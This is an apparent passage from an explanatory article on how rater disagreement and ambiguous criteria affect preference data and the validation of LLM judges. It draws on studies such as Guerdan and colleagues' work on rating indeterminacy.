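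Choosing B makes sense if the raters' values differ and the developer wants everyone to find the reply acceptable. If the developer meant "helpful" to mean complete, the four low scores for A came from misreading the instructions and led to the wrong choice. Careless low scores would have the same effect. A high level of caution also gives a small minority something close to a veto.

Zou and colleagues report that their method reduced disagreement and the number of very poor results, while average quality stayed competitive. In everyday use, people don't score each reply before the assistant sends it, so the method estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations. The researchers compared these estimates with real human disagreement, but the approach deserves some suspicion because the standard reward models tested in *Diverging Preferences* were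 so poor at detecting when raters disagreed.

### When a model does the judging

Replacing raters with an AI judge cuts costs and removes mistakes caused by boredom, but the judge still has to interpret words such as "helpful". It may do so more uniformly than a large workforce would, so any misreading would affect every pair of replies.

The judge's interpretation may also be much closer to some people's than to others'. Before Lin and colleagues adapted their model to any expert, its scores matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2%. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated the relevance of 280 papers, with modest agreement (kappa 0.31). Kappa was −0.01 between one person and ChatGPT, no better than chance, and 0.17 between the other person and Claude. The paper suggests that people and models used different criteria for relevance. With two people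 and one topic, this is only an illustration, and the low agreement could also come from erratic scoring.

Developers normally check an LLM judge by comparing its labels with people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how this can mislead when the criteria are ambiguous. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" is, and 60% think both are, but everyone has to pick one. If raters who accept both labels pick "toxic" 10% of the time, the comment gets 20 + 6 = 26% of the votes for "toxic". If they pick it 90% of the time, it gets 20 + 54 = 74%. The majority label changes even though the raters' views of the comment are the same in both cases.

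An AI judge might also accept both labels but tend to pick "toxic" where people tend to pick "not toxic". Measured against the majority label, it would look inaccurate even though it interpreted the criteria as most people did. A judge that accepted only "not toxic" would look more accurate.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual checks performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, attributes the problem partly to criteria with more than one valid interpretation. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters tick every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it.

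Their calculations assume that all raters who accept both labels choose between them the same way. If such raters usually pick "toxic" in one country and "not toxic" in another, raters in the two countries will appear to disagree about comments they see the same way. Letting raters tick both labels would also reveal this, though it would make the form slightly longer.
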